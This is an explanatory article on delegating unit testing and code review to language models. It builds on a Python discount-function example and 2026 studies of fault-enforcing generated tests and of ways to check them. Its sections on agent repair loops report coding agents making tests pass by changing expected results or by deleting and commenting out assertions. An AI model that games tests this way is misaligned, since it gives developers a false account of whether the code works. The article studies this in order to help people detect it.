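# Using language models to write unit tests and review code: what people still need to check

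## Tests, code review and what developers now delegate

Unit testing and code review are two ways software developers look for mistakes in a program before its users run into them. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. In a code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the product. Developers used to do most of this by hand, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the tests and post the review comments. Many developers now delegate this work to the models and check the results themselves. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well people do that checking and how much of it is worth their time.

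### Unit tests

Suppose an online shop has the rule "orders of 100 dollars or more get 10% off", and a developer has written this function for it in the language Python:

```python
def amount_due(order_total):
    if order_total > 100:
        return order_total * 0.9
    return order_total
```

The function has a fault one character long. The sign `>` means "more than", and the rule needs `>=`, "at least". A customer whose order comes to exactly 100 dollars pays 100 instead of 90, while everybody else pays the right amount. A unit test for that case takes two lines:

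```python
def test_order_of_exactly_100_gets_discount():
    assert amount_due(100) == 90
```

The second line calls the function with an order of 100 and checks that it returns 90. This line is an assertion, the part of a test that specifies the expected result and fails if the code returns anything else. It fails here because the function above returns 100.

The number 90 came from the shop's rule and cannot have come from the code. The rule is the oracle here. An oracle is any source that gives a tester the correct result for an input, such as a requirement, a document or a colleague who knows how the shop sets its prices. In *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a review of 178 studies, Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the word more narrowly, for the expected behaviour as the test itself encodes it. The distinction is useful because a test can contain a wrong assertion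 even when the rule it should have followed is clear. The rest of a test, which Chu and colleagues call the prefix, sets up the inputs and calls the code. Here the prefix is a single number. For code that fetches data over a network, the prefix can be most of the work of writing the test, and may include a mock, a stand-in for a real component that lets the test run without it.

Teams write unit tests to catch logic errors early, especially at boundaries such as the 100-dollar line, and to prevent regressions, where a later change breaks something that used to work. To catch regressions, they keep the tests in a growing collection, the test suite, and run it again after every change. A correct test can therefore be useful for years, but a wrong one will fail on correct code for as long as it stays in the suite. Chu and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which writing tests by hand takes more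 than 15% of development time.

Coverage, a common measure of a test suite, is the share of code lines or branches that the tests run, whether or not they check the results. Two tests, with orders of 50 and 150 dollars, run every line and both branches of the discount function. Coverage is 100% and both tests pass, but the customer with the 100-dollar order still pays too much. Coverage would stay at 100% even if the developer removed the checks and left only the calls `amount_due(50)` and `amount_due(150)`. Coverage is good for finding code that no test runs, but much less useful for judging the code that the tests do run.

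Programs that generate tests are older than language models. EvoSuite, a Java tool, evolves test cases, keeping those that reach more of the code. KLEE treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead down each path. Either method suits a condition like the one in the discount function, where it only has to find an input for each side, but neither can supply the 90. Chu and colleagues point out that a search aimed at coverage does not directly encode what the program is for. A language model can propose an expected result from the shop's rule in English, the comments and the function's name. That result may be wrong because the model lacked some of the context, the rule was ambiguous or the model made a mistake.

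### Code review

Developers on a shared project rarely edit the common code directly. Instead, a developer changes a separate copy and opens a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed so that others can review them before anyone merges the change. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the author answers or revises, and eventually someone approves the change. For example, a reviewer who knows the shop's rule might write next to the condition, "What about an order of exactly 100?"

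Most people think of review as a way to find defects of this kind, and reviewers also catch problems that are hard to test for, such as a misleading name or a change that nobody asked for. Review spreads knowledge too. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani observes that teams learned how their systems fitted together by reading each other's changes, largely without anyone planning it. Osmani calls this review's "second job", one that disappears for a developer who works alone. Review can also divide responsibility. Once a colleague has approved the discount code, two people understand it and share responsibility for it when a customer complains.

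A model's review can achieve one of these purposes but not another. An AI reviewer, a language-model tool that reads a pull request and posts comments on it, may flag the `>` as readily as a colleague would. But a colleague who skips the change because the tool has reviewed it learns nothing about how the shop computes its prices.

### Why handing over the writing can pay

The developer knows what a good set of tests looks like. For a rule with a threshold, that means one order below the threshold, one exactly on it and one above it. The model writes the three tests, and the developer checks them against the rule. In code review, the model reads the change and proposes objections, and the developer decides which of them deserve action.

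This can save time because reading is often quicker than writing. Someone who would need ten minutes to set up a test may need only a few seconds to see that an order of 100 dollars should cost 90. The saving has to cover the errors that get past the reader, though. Let *W* be the minutes it takes to write a test by hand and *C* the minutes it takes to request one and check it. Let *q* be the additional share of tests that end up wrong in the suite, compared with writing by hand, and *L* the minutes that each of those eventually costs. Delegation pays when

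*W* − *C* > *q* × *L*.

In an invented but plausible example, a developer spends two minutes requesting and checking a test that would take ten minutes to write by hand, which saves eight minutes. If one test in fifty slips through wrong and later causes five hours of confusion, the average loss is six minutes per test, so the developer still saves two. At one in twenty-five, the average loss is twelve minutes, and writing the tests by hand would have been faster. The value of *q* depends on both the model and the reader, because a wrong test does harm only if the reader overlooks it. Approving tests without reading them brings *C* close to zero, but *q* then rises to the rate at which the model writes wrong tests.

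The arrangement assumes that the reader notices errors, and developers seem to rely on that assumption. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 48% of 14,304 respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, three times as many as picked any other answer. Only 7% said they trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. These answers don't show how often people are right when they believe they have verified something.

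Osmani doubts that reading code is still faster than producing it. In Osmani's account, human review kept up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, but an agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. This is compatible with the calculation above, since reading a single test may still be faster than writing it oneself. But developers now receive more tests and changes to review, so the number that nobody has read properly can grow even if each one saves time.

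### How far delegation has gone

Writing tests is one of the more common uses of AI in programming. Of the 1,149 respondents to this question in Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 75% reported that they, their team or their company had used AI tools to generate tests, and 55% reported using them for code review. More respondents rated the tools very or extremely effective for generating tests (59%) than for code review (47%). Sonar sells software that checks code, so it has an interest in the subject. The answers are also old for this field, since Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026) dates the survey to October, before the sharp growth of the following year.

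Records of actual projects give a lower figure for tests. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had written 16.4% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that added tests in ten open-source TypeScript projects. The share ranged from 1.9% in a large Microsoft project to 100% in a small one with five contributors. The 16.4% is lower than Sonar's 75% mostly because the two numbers count different things. Sonar's respondents could answer yes after a single use. Yoshimoto and colleagues credited a commit to AI only if a coding agent had written every line of every test in it. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and opens pull requests by itself, so a test that a developer copied from a chatbot would have counted as human work. However, the team chose the ten projects for their high volume of AI-written tests, which would have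 raised the figure.

Coding agents have also become more likely to include tests in their pull requests. In *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) studied about 33,600 pull requests by five agents in popular projects. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Most of that rise comes from OpenAI's Codex, which first appears in the data in May. By July, Codex was opening more than two thirds of the pull requests, and 58% of its pull requests added or modified tests. The July share for the other four agents together was about 38%, calculated from the monthly counts. The study did not examine the quality of the tests.

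GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, reported that more than 40% of the pull requests on its platform in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). That was 110 million pull requests, about six times the March number. An agent's draft may change a good deal before anyone merges it, but a survey gives some idea of how much survives as the agent wrote it. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. On average, they estimated that agents had fully written about 47% of their previous month's code, and around 22% put the figure above 80%.

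AI review has also grown. Osmani wrote in June 2026 that, according to GitHub, its own review tool, Copilot, had completed more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in under a year. More than one in five reviews on the platform involved an agent.

### How a coding agent produces a test

When asked to test the discount function, a coding agent first reads it and usually some of the surrounding code and tests. It then writes and runs a test file. The first attempt may fail because of a minor mistake, such as a misspelt file name or a call to a function that does not exist. The agent adds the error message to the model's input, the model edits the test, and the agent runs it again. These steps repeat until the test passes or the agent stops. In the studies that Chu and colleagues reviewed, such feedback helped to produce tests that run, but its effect on whether the assertions were correct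 and whether the tests found faults varied between studies.

The discount function shows why running tests and repairing failures can fall short. Suppose the agent has written the earlier test, which expects 90 for an order of 100. The test fails because the function returns 100. The agent can make it pass by changing `>` to `>=` in the function or by changing 90 to 100 in the test. The test runner reports a pass either way, but the second edit leaves a fault-enforcing test, one that passes on the faulty code and will fail as soon as somebody fixes it. Somebody has to check the shop's rule to know which edit is right.

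Work on a test can continue after it passes. Haque and colleagues found that test files from the original submission changed again after the pull request was opened in 4% of the relevant cases for Codex and 59% for Devin, another coding agent. They could not tell whether people or agents made the later changes. A reviewer may also have more expected values to check against the rule in an AI-written test than in one written by hand. In the projects Yoshimoto and colleagues studied, the median number of assertions per test was two for AI-written tests and one for human-written tests.

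Checking can fail in two ways. A developer may accept a wrong test or a wrong change. For instance, they might glance at an assertion that an order of 100 dollars costs 100, see that it passes, and miss that the order should have been discounted. Nothing flags the mistake, and the test will fail if someone later fixes the overcharge. A developer may also spend effort on review comments that do not matter. An AI reviewer might post five remarks on the discount function, four about renaming `order_total` or adding a code comment and one about the boundary. The developer has to read all five to find the useful one, and may stop before reaching it after seeing too many trivial remarks.

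## Telling the model what the code should do

Whether a generated test is correct depends heavily on what information the developer gives the model. A model given the shop's discount rule can work out that a 100-dollar order should cost 90 dollars, but a model given only the code has to infer the price from a function that calculates it incorrectly.

### The oracle problem

Testers call the difficulty of finding the correct result for an input the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, explains it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. To judge whether the function is right to return false for 1900, a tester has to know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Anyone can look up that rule, but the rule for pricing an order may exist only in a contract or be known only to a colleague.

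If a model sees only the discount function, the condition `order_total > 100` is its only evidence of where the discount begins. That condition implies that an order of exactly 100 gets no discount, so the model writes `assert amount_due(100) == 100`. The reasoning is fine, and a person who didn't know the shop's rule would probably write the same line.

Models seem worse at predicting the expected result than at choosing the input. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) had five models write both programs and tests, and kept 6,066 programs with faults that were hard to expose. The inputs in the generated tests made between 32% and 39% of these programs behave differently from a correct version, depending on how the team selected the tests, but the assertions caught only 1% to 2% of the faults. In the shop example, the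 tests often tried an order of exactly 100 dollars but wrongly expected it to cost 100.

### Where the expected result can come from

A developer asking a model for tests can supply the code alone, code with documentation, a written requirement or a few worked examples, or can ask for the tests before any code exists. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what you would point to if you had to defend a test's verdict. Just over half of the studies they reviewed used no specification.

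The code alone is the easiest source to supply. It is always available and never out of date, and the model usually needs some of it to write a test that runs. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) took tests that exposed 36 real Java bugs, removed the assertions and asked two older models to fill them in. Given only the rest of the test, the models wrote assertions that distinguished the faulty code from the fixed code in 41% of attempts. Adding the faulty method made no difference, but adding the whole class around it raised the figure to 54%. Much of that gain probably came from more tests compiling (76%, up from 49%). Code is also the right source when the aim is to preserve current behaviour, for example before reorganising a program that customers already rely on. Such tests catch later changes but not faults already in the code.

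Documentation can supply the purpose that the code leaves out. If the discount function had the comment "orders of 100 dollars or more", a model could notice the conflict with `>`. But documentation goes out of date, and some of it is based on the code itself. In *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey of 95 sources, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out that a description generated from faulty code still derives from that code, even if the next model sees only the description.

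A written requirement is independent of the code and can therefore contradict it. But requirements are often incomplete. The shop's rule does not specify whether the 100 dollars include delivery, and a model that fills the gap with a guess may write a test that rejects correct code. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that sorts records. If the requirement doesn't specify how to order two records that tie, a test that accepts only one order can reject correct code.

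Examples from the developer take seconds to write and can settle such questions. "An order of 100 costs 90" makes clear that an order of exactly 100 gets the discount, but not how to treat delivery. Some tools ask the developer for examples. TiCoder, one of the systems in Liang and colleagues' survey, uses the developer's feedback on proposed tests to clarify what the code should do.

A bug report already contains an example of what the code should do. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model received the description and the fix for each of 29 real Python bugs. Its tests caught 20 of the bugs, while the projects' existing tests caught 5. The comparison favours the model because it was given the bug to look for, whereas the developers had written their tests for general use. Still, the result suggests that a good time to ask a model for a test is when fixing a bug.

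If the model writes the tests before the code exists, it has no implementation to copy. The developer can also review the expected results as a short statement of what the code should do. But somebody must decide how the function will behave, and how other code will call it, before seeing anything work.

### Four kinds of test

Running a test on both the faulty code and the fixed code shows how the test relates to the fault. The discount function illustrates each possible outcome.

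| Assertion | Faulty code (`>`) | Fixed code (`>=`) | Kind of test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `amount_due(100) == 90` | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| `amount_due(100) == 100` | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| `amount_due(200) == 180` | passes | passes | weak |
| `amount_due(50) == 45` | fails | fails | invalid |

"Weak" here means weak at catching this one fault. The test with a 200-dollar order would be useful if somebody later changed the discount to 20% by mistake. The invalid test is wrong about the rule because it requires a discount on a small order.

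The developer who receives these tests has only the faulty code, and so sees only the first column of results. The fault-enforcing and weak tests both pass on that code, while the fault-revealing and invalid tests both fail. The developer can tell the tests in each pair apart only by checking them against the shop's rule.

### How often generated tests enforce a fault

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often each kind turns up when a developer requests tests for a faulty change. They took 145 merged pull requests from the Python libraries SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They treated the merged code as correct and planted small faults in or near the functions that each pull request had changed. Some faults replaced one comparison sign with another,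 as in the discount function. This produced 60,780 mutants, copies of the code with one deliberate fault each.

The team discarded every mutant that the project's own tests caught, because they assumed a developer would not have merged it. They also discarded a mutant if a model failed in eight attempts to write a test that distinguished it from the original. Each remaining mutant therefore had a fault that the project's tests missed but another test could detect.

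Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and the differences between them. It never saw the correct version. The model wrote a test aimed at the changed lines and had up to six turns to revise it until the test ran those lines and passed. This produced 16,416 tests, which the team ran on both versions of the code.

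| Kind of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by 3.5 to 6.5 times. The exact rates are uncertain because pull requests differed widely (the 95% interval for SciPy runs from 8% to 26%), but fault-enforcing tests were more common in all three projects. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

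Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected the code to raise an error. In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings failed. The generated test passed only if that call failed. A test that expects an error from an ordinary call is therefore worth checking.

Charoosaei and colleagues also followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and a test that enforced it through up to 49 later pull requests, putting the same fault back into each new version of the code. The median follow-up was four to nine months, depending on the project. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced the fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code, and almost none had begun to catch the fault. The developers' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% for Qiskit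 and 8% for pandas.

In another simulation, which the team describes as a deliberately adverse stress test, up to 24 faults accumulated in one codebase along with their tests. By the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults. Waiting for ordinary development to expose these tests does not seem to work.

### Why keeping the tests that pass makes this worse

Tools that generate tests usually keep tests that pass and repair or discard tests that fail. This removes bad tests when the code is correct, but when the code is faulty, it removes every test that reveals the fault, because those tests fail. The remaining tests either miss the fault or require the faulty behavior.

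Charoosaei and colleagues kept the tests that still failed after six turns so they could count what the rule discards. When the rule is applied to their counts, 11% of the remaining tests for Qiskit, 21% for SciPy and 29% for pandas enforce the fault, and none reveals it.

A developer who instead investigates every failure will spend most of that time on bad tests. By the same counts, only one failing test in seven to nine pointed to the planted fault, and the rest were wrong. On correct code, every failing test would be wrong. But when the code does have a fault, these failures are the only sign of it that the generated tests give.

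Repairing a failing test can be worse than discarding it, for example when a coding agent makes the discount test pass by changing the expected result from 90 to 100. Liang and colleagues argue that changing a test's expected result needs different evidence from repairing its setup (adding a missing import, for example).

The rates in this experiment apply only where the code is already faulty. If one change in twenty contained a fault that the existing tests missed, roughly four to nine generated tests in a thousand would enforce a fault. That is well below the 27 in a thousand at which delegation would stop being worthwhile in the previous section's invented example, though other kinds of wrong test would add to the total. Planted faults are simpler than many real ones, and the team kept only faults that a model had detected, which probably made fault-revealing tests look more common than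 they are. The team tested only one small model. It suspects that stronger models might enforce faults more often, because they follow the instruction to produce a passing test more faithfully, but it did not check this.

### What changes with real bugs and a description

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used real bugs and larger models. The study took 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in open-source Java projects with the faulty and fixed versions of the code. Eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote tests from different inputs, and the researchers ran every test on both versions.

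One of these inputs was a description the model had written from the faulty code. The team asked the model to state what the method was for, without quoting the code, and then left the code out of the request for tests.

| What the model had when writing tests | Fault-enforcing | Fault-revealing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The faulty code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| The faulty code and the description | 3.8% | 3.2% |
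| The description only | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Neither | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| The fixed code | 0.5% | 8.5% |

With the faulty code as input, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by only about 1.3 to 1. Zhao and colleagues did not require tests to pass, which may explain much of the difference from Charoosaei and colleagues' results, although the languages, faults and models also differed. When Zhao and colleagues added three rounds of repair, the faulty code led to 32 more fault-enforcing tests and 18 more fault-revealing ones per model. Using the description instead led to 18 more fault-enforcing tests and 36 more fault-revealing ones.

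Adding the description to the faulty code barely helped. The model did better only when the description replaced the code. A description written from faulty code can still help because it may state the method's purpose without repeating the mistake in its details. For example, one method was supposed to check whether two pieces of text had the same characters, but it wrongly returned false when Java stored them as different types. The description gave the general purpose, and the resulting test exposed the bug.

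A more demanding request to look for mistakes before describing the method reduced fault-enforcing tests to 1.9% and raised fault-revealing ones to 5.0%. The team read the descriptions that two of the models wrote this way and found that 15% and 21% still contained the bug, while 62% and 47% described the correct behaviour. This approach probably works best where the code's purpose is common knowledge. The discount function contains no sign that the discount should begin at exactly 100 dollars, so a model describing it would most likely write "orders over 100 dollars".

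The last row of the table shows that correct code is an excellent source for tests, better than any description the team tried, but a developer rarely knows whether the code is correct. On the fixed code, replacing the code with a description left compilation failures, false alarms and coverage about the same, so using a description as a precaution does little harm.

A description written independently of the code helps more. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five mostly small models solve standard programming exercises and kept solutions with faults that were fairly hard to expose. The same models then wrote tests from the exercise text, from the faulty solution or from both. Tests written from the text alone detected, on average, 13 percentage points more of the faults than tests written from both, and 15 points more than tests written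 from the code alone. Once a model had the code, adding the text made no statistically significant difference.

Step-by-step reasoning and self-checking did not close the gap. Asking for more tests did not seem to be the answer either. With Claude Haiku 4.5, one self-checking method produced almost twice as many tests but still found fewer faults than tests written from the plain exercise text. On one set of exercises, even deliberately vague versions of the text did better than text and code together, by 11 to 14 points.

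In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) took ten Defects4J bugs and rewrote the behaviour behind each fix as a non-technical requirement. They then asked five models to write code that would compute the correct results, without showing them the program. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, matched the researchers' reading of the requirement on 89% of the test cases and the actual program on 86%. Four of the five models matched the requirement more often than the program. All five were perfect on a time-zone calendar bug, but none handled a rule for choosing a number type by counting decimal digits. The study is a small pilot, and its requirements were unusually helpful because the researchers wrote them after seeing the fix, whereas a real requirement might not mention the case where the code goes wrong.

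Requirements are far from a complete solution. When Hamidi and colleagues hid the code and supplied the task description and inputs that triggered the fault, fault detection rose by only about 6.6 percentage points on average.

### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Stronger models do much better when they have a complete statement of what the program should do. Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *VIBEPASS*, gave 12 models 173 faulty solutions to algorithm puzzles, along with the text of each puzzle, and asked for a test that exposed the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding in 80% of cases when told the solution was faulty and in 75% when it had to decide that for itself. The averages for the 12 models were 61% and 50%.

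A model that found an input exposing the fault nearly always gave the correct expected result too. For these puzzles, the oracle problem was close to solved, and finding the right input was harder. The best models followed the puzzle text despite the faulty code, whereas faulty code had apparently stopped the smaller models in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment from doing so.

Telling the models to look for a fault may have helped, but probably not by itself. Zhao and colleagues gave models a similar instruction with the faulty code but no specification, and the tests hardly improved. Puzzle texts are also far more precise than most business requirements. Because all 173 solutions were faulty, the results don't show how often the models would wrongly report faults in correct code.

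Without a specification, a more capable model may reproduce a fault more reliably. Zhao and colleagues found fault-enforcing tests in 4.6% of the output of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and in 2.9% of that of other models. The models that wrote the most fault-revealing tests from fixed code also tended to write the most fault-enforcing tests from faulty code (a correlation of 0.90 between the counts). This makes sense if those models are better at working out what code does, since they would then write tests that match its mistakes as well as its correct behaviour.

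Newer models appear to write fewer seriously flawed tests in ordinary work. In one project covered by *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026), 3.7% of sampled tests by Claude Opus 4.6 and later models had critical defects, compared with 10.3% for Opus 4.5 and earlier. That comparison does not separate tests of faulty code from other tests. Even the latest coding agents often miss their own mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that the tests agents wrote for their own work barely lowered the chance of an unnoticed error.

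### Writing the tests before or after the code

Mark Seemann, a programmer who writes the ploeh blog, objects to generating tests for finished code at all. "Without human engagement, tests strike me as mere ceremony," he wrote in a January 2026 post, arguing that developers gain trust in a test by first seeing it fail. A developer who writes a test before the feature exists expects it to fail, and the failure is some evidence that the test can detect the missing behaviour. A test generated for existing code usually passes straight away, so nobody has seen it detect anything, and it may contain an assertion that can never fail.

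For tests written after the code, Seemann suggests breaking the code on purpose, checking that the test fails and then restoring the code. This finds assertions that can never fail, but it doesn't find fault-enforcing tests. If a developer changed the faulty discount function to return 0 for every order, the test expecting 100 would fail. It would pass again once the developer restored the faulty code, so somebody still has to check the 100 against the discount rule.

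In the test-first alternative, the model writes a test, and the developer reviews it and watches it fail before letting the model write the code. The developer also checks that the model has not altered the test. Seemann considers this sound if a person carries out those steps, but sees little difference from writing the tests afterwards if an agent runs through them faster than anyone can follow. Seemann also suggests that developers write the tests themselves and leave the code to the model, but doubts that many will, because most dislike writing tests.

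Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment supports the test-first side. When a model was asked for tests in a conversation that already contained its faulty solution, as happens when a developer asks a chatbot for code and then for tests, its tests detected about 14% of the faults. Tests from a fresh conversation that contained only the exercise text detected about 25%. But nobody used the better tests to write code, so the experiment measured the benefit of hiding the code from the model rather than of writing tests first. A developer who has already finished the code can still get that benefit by opening a new session and supplying only the requirement.

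Writing the tests first does not protect against a misread rule. If a model takes "100 dollars or more" to mean "more than 100 dollars", it will write a test that expects 100. The test will fail at first because the function doesn't exist, and the model will then write code that makes it pass. In Seemann's procedure, only the developer's review of the test would catch the mistake.

### What to put in the request

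A request for tests of the discount function might read as follows:

> Write unit tests for `amount_due(order_total)`, which takes an order total in dollars and returns what the customer pays. The rule is that orders of 100 dollars or more get 10% off. For example, an order of 99 costs 99 and an order of 100 costs 90. Follow the style of the tests in `test_delivery.py`. Work out each expected result from the rule or the examples, without reading the body of the function, and quote the words you relied on in a comment above the assertion. If the rule does not settle a case, ask me. If a test fails, show me the failure and don't change the expected result.

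The function's name and input let the model write a test that runs, and an existing test file shows it the project's conventions. For a more complicated class, the developer would also need to show how to create the objects involved. The model doesn't need to see the lines that calculate the price for any of this. A coding agent that opens files by itself may read those lines even if told not to, so it is safer to start a session without access to them or to request the tests before the code exists.

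The two examples fit on one line and specify what happens at the boundary, where the code goes wrong. The quoted words let the reader check each number. If a test asserted that an order of 100 costs 100, it would appear under the words "100 dollars or more get 10% off", and the contradiction would be easy to see. The request for questions gives the model an alternative to guessing, for example about whether the total includes delivery. The final instruction keeps tests that reveal faults from being lost during repair.

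Often nobody has written the rule down. The developer can then ask a model to describe what the code appears to do, and correct that description before using it to request the tests. For the discount function, the developer would change "over 100 dollars" to "100 dollars or more". The developer has to know the rule to do this, but corrects it in one sentence instead of in several assertions later.

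## Checking a generated test suite

Even with a careful prompt, a language model can write tests that don't run, check nothing or expect the wrong result. Automatic checks can find the tests that don't run and many of those that check nothing, so it makes sense to run those checks first and then read the tests that remain.

Suppose the model has returned two tests for the discount function, which still has the faulty condition `order_total > 100`:

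```python
def test_small_order_pays_full_price():
    assert amount_due(50) == 50

def test_large_order_gets_discount():
    assert amount_due(200) == 180
```

Both tests are correct and both pass, but neither reveals the fault.

### Run the suite several times

Running the tests once shows which ones crash, fail or don't compile. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote Java tests for 895 complex functions, using four prompting methods. About 28% of the 14,320 test files were unusable, ranging from 13% for GPT-5.4 to 65% for the much smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B. In *Prompt engineering in LLMs for automated unit test generation* (Ouédraogo, Kaboré and colleagues, 2026), which used older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Mistral models), up to 86% of tests failed to compile. A coding agent that runs its own tests will usually repair such errors before the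 developer sees them. A test that still fails because its expected result differs from the code's actual result is worth keeping, since it may have found a fault.

Rerunning the tests finds flaky ones, which pass on some runs and fail on others although the code hasn't changed. Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, used GPT-4o and a Mistral model to extend the test suites of four database systems, and ran each new test 30 times. In each system, fewer than 1% of the passing tests were flaky. Of the 115 flaky tests, 72 relied on the database returning rows in an order it doesn't guarantee.

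The models also copied flakiness from the tests they were shown. When the team added an assertion to the existing tests that failed at random half the time, about two thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL also contained it. Unstable tests are therefore worth fixing before a model uses them as examples of style.

Running a test more times makes an intermittent failure more likely to show up. A test that fails 15% of the time has a 99% chance of failing at least once in 30 runs, but only a 56% chance in five. One that fails 1% of the time will probably pass all 30. Some of the runs should include the whole suite, because a test can pass alone and fail after another test has changed shared data. Repeated runs won't expose a wrong expected value, because a test that expects the wrong price usually gives the same result every time.

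### Break the code and watch each test fail

Next, the developer breaks the code on purpose, as Mark Seemann advises. If the developer changes 0.9 to 0.5, an order of 200 dollars costs 100 and the large-order test fails. The small-order test still passes because the change doesn't affect small orders. Checking that test requires a different break, such as returning 0 for any order up to 100 dollars.

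The test also has to fail for the right reason. If the broken function crashes, every test that calls it fails, even one with no assertions. Shi and colleagues call this an incidental kill and give the test no credit for it. It is better to make the function return a wrong value and check that the failure message shows an expected value of 180 and an actual value of 100.

This step catches tests that can never fail. Panta, one of the tools Shi and colleagues used, produced a placeholder test in 30% of cases, with `assertTrue(true)` as its only assertion. Some other tests caught the error raised by their own failed check, so they passed whatever the code did. Long repair sessions can also produce tests that never fail. Bekmyradov (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Generated Unit Tests*, gave models up to ten rounds to fix compilation errors, and they sometimes did so by deleting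 assertions or commenting them out.

### Read the coverage report

The tests at 50 and 200 dollars already reach 100% coverage without revealing the fault, so the coverage report is more useful when it shows code that the tests didn't run.

The gaps in generated suites are often in error handling. Shi and colleagues deleted the contents of catch blocks, the parts of a Java program that deal with errors, and the tests detected only about 10% of the deletions. In the other cases, either no test reached the block or no assertion depended on what it did. The tests detected 31% of the deletions in default branches, which run when none of the listed cases applies.

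Coverage doesn't show which inputs are missing. The tests in the same study nearly always included both values of a true-or-false input, but they included an empty input in 39% of the cases where one was possible, a null (missing) value in 35% and a negative number in 24%. Some of these gaps may be harmless, because the study counted a missing null as a gap for every input that could technically be null, even if no real caller would send one.

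The study's list of inputs is still a good checklist. It includes values below, on and above every fixed number that the code compares with an input, so checking the discount suite against it would show that there is no test at 100. The list would also include a negative order, perhaps a refund. The shop's rule doesn't mention these, so the developer would have to ask the shop how to handle them.

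It is best to measure coverage with only the passing tests. In about 4% of the test files, an assertion failed because it did not match the code's behavior, but a coverage tool would still have counted the lines that ran before the failure.

### Run mutation testing

Mutation testing automates the deliberate breaking of code. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every copy. A mutant is killed if any test fails and survives if they all pass. Here are four mutants of the faulty discount function and the results they return for the two tests.

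| Change | Order of 50 | Order of 200 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `> 100` becomes `< 100` | 45 | 200 | killed |
| `* 0.9` becomes `/ 0.9` | 50 | 222.22 | killed |
| `> 100` becomes `>= 100` | 50 | 180 | survives |
| `return order_total` becomes `return order_total * 1` | 50 | 180 | survives, equivalent |

The last mutant is equivalent to the original. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so no test could ever kill it. The mutation score leaves such mutants out:

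mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Suppose a tool makes 20 mutants of a larger piece of code, of which 2 are equivalent, and the tests kill 12. The score is 12 out of 18, or 67%. The other six mutants survive, which means somebody could make those changes to the program without any test failing. If the developer forgot to remove the equivalent mutants, the score would be 60%, and even a perfect suite could not get above 90%. No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a person or a model has to look through the survivors.

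Unlike coverage, mutation testing detects missing assertions. Without their assertions, the discount tests would no longer kill the mutants in the first two rows. The main drawback is the computing time, since the tool may have to run the suite once for every mutant. In Bekmyradov's study, one full experiment on SAP HANA, including generating the tests, took about five days on a 48-core machine, even with a limited set of changes. A developer can reduce the time by mutating only the functions in the current pull request.

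### How a wrong test can raise the mutation score

The surviving mutant with `>=` is the correct program. To kill it, a developer or an agent could add this test:

```python
def test_order_of_100_pays_full_price():
    assert amount_due(100) == 100
```

The test passes on the faulty code and fails on the mutant, so the tool records a kill. If this mutant was one of the six survivors in the calculation above, the score rises to at least 13 out of 18, or 72%. But the suite is worse than before because the new test is fault-enforcing.

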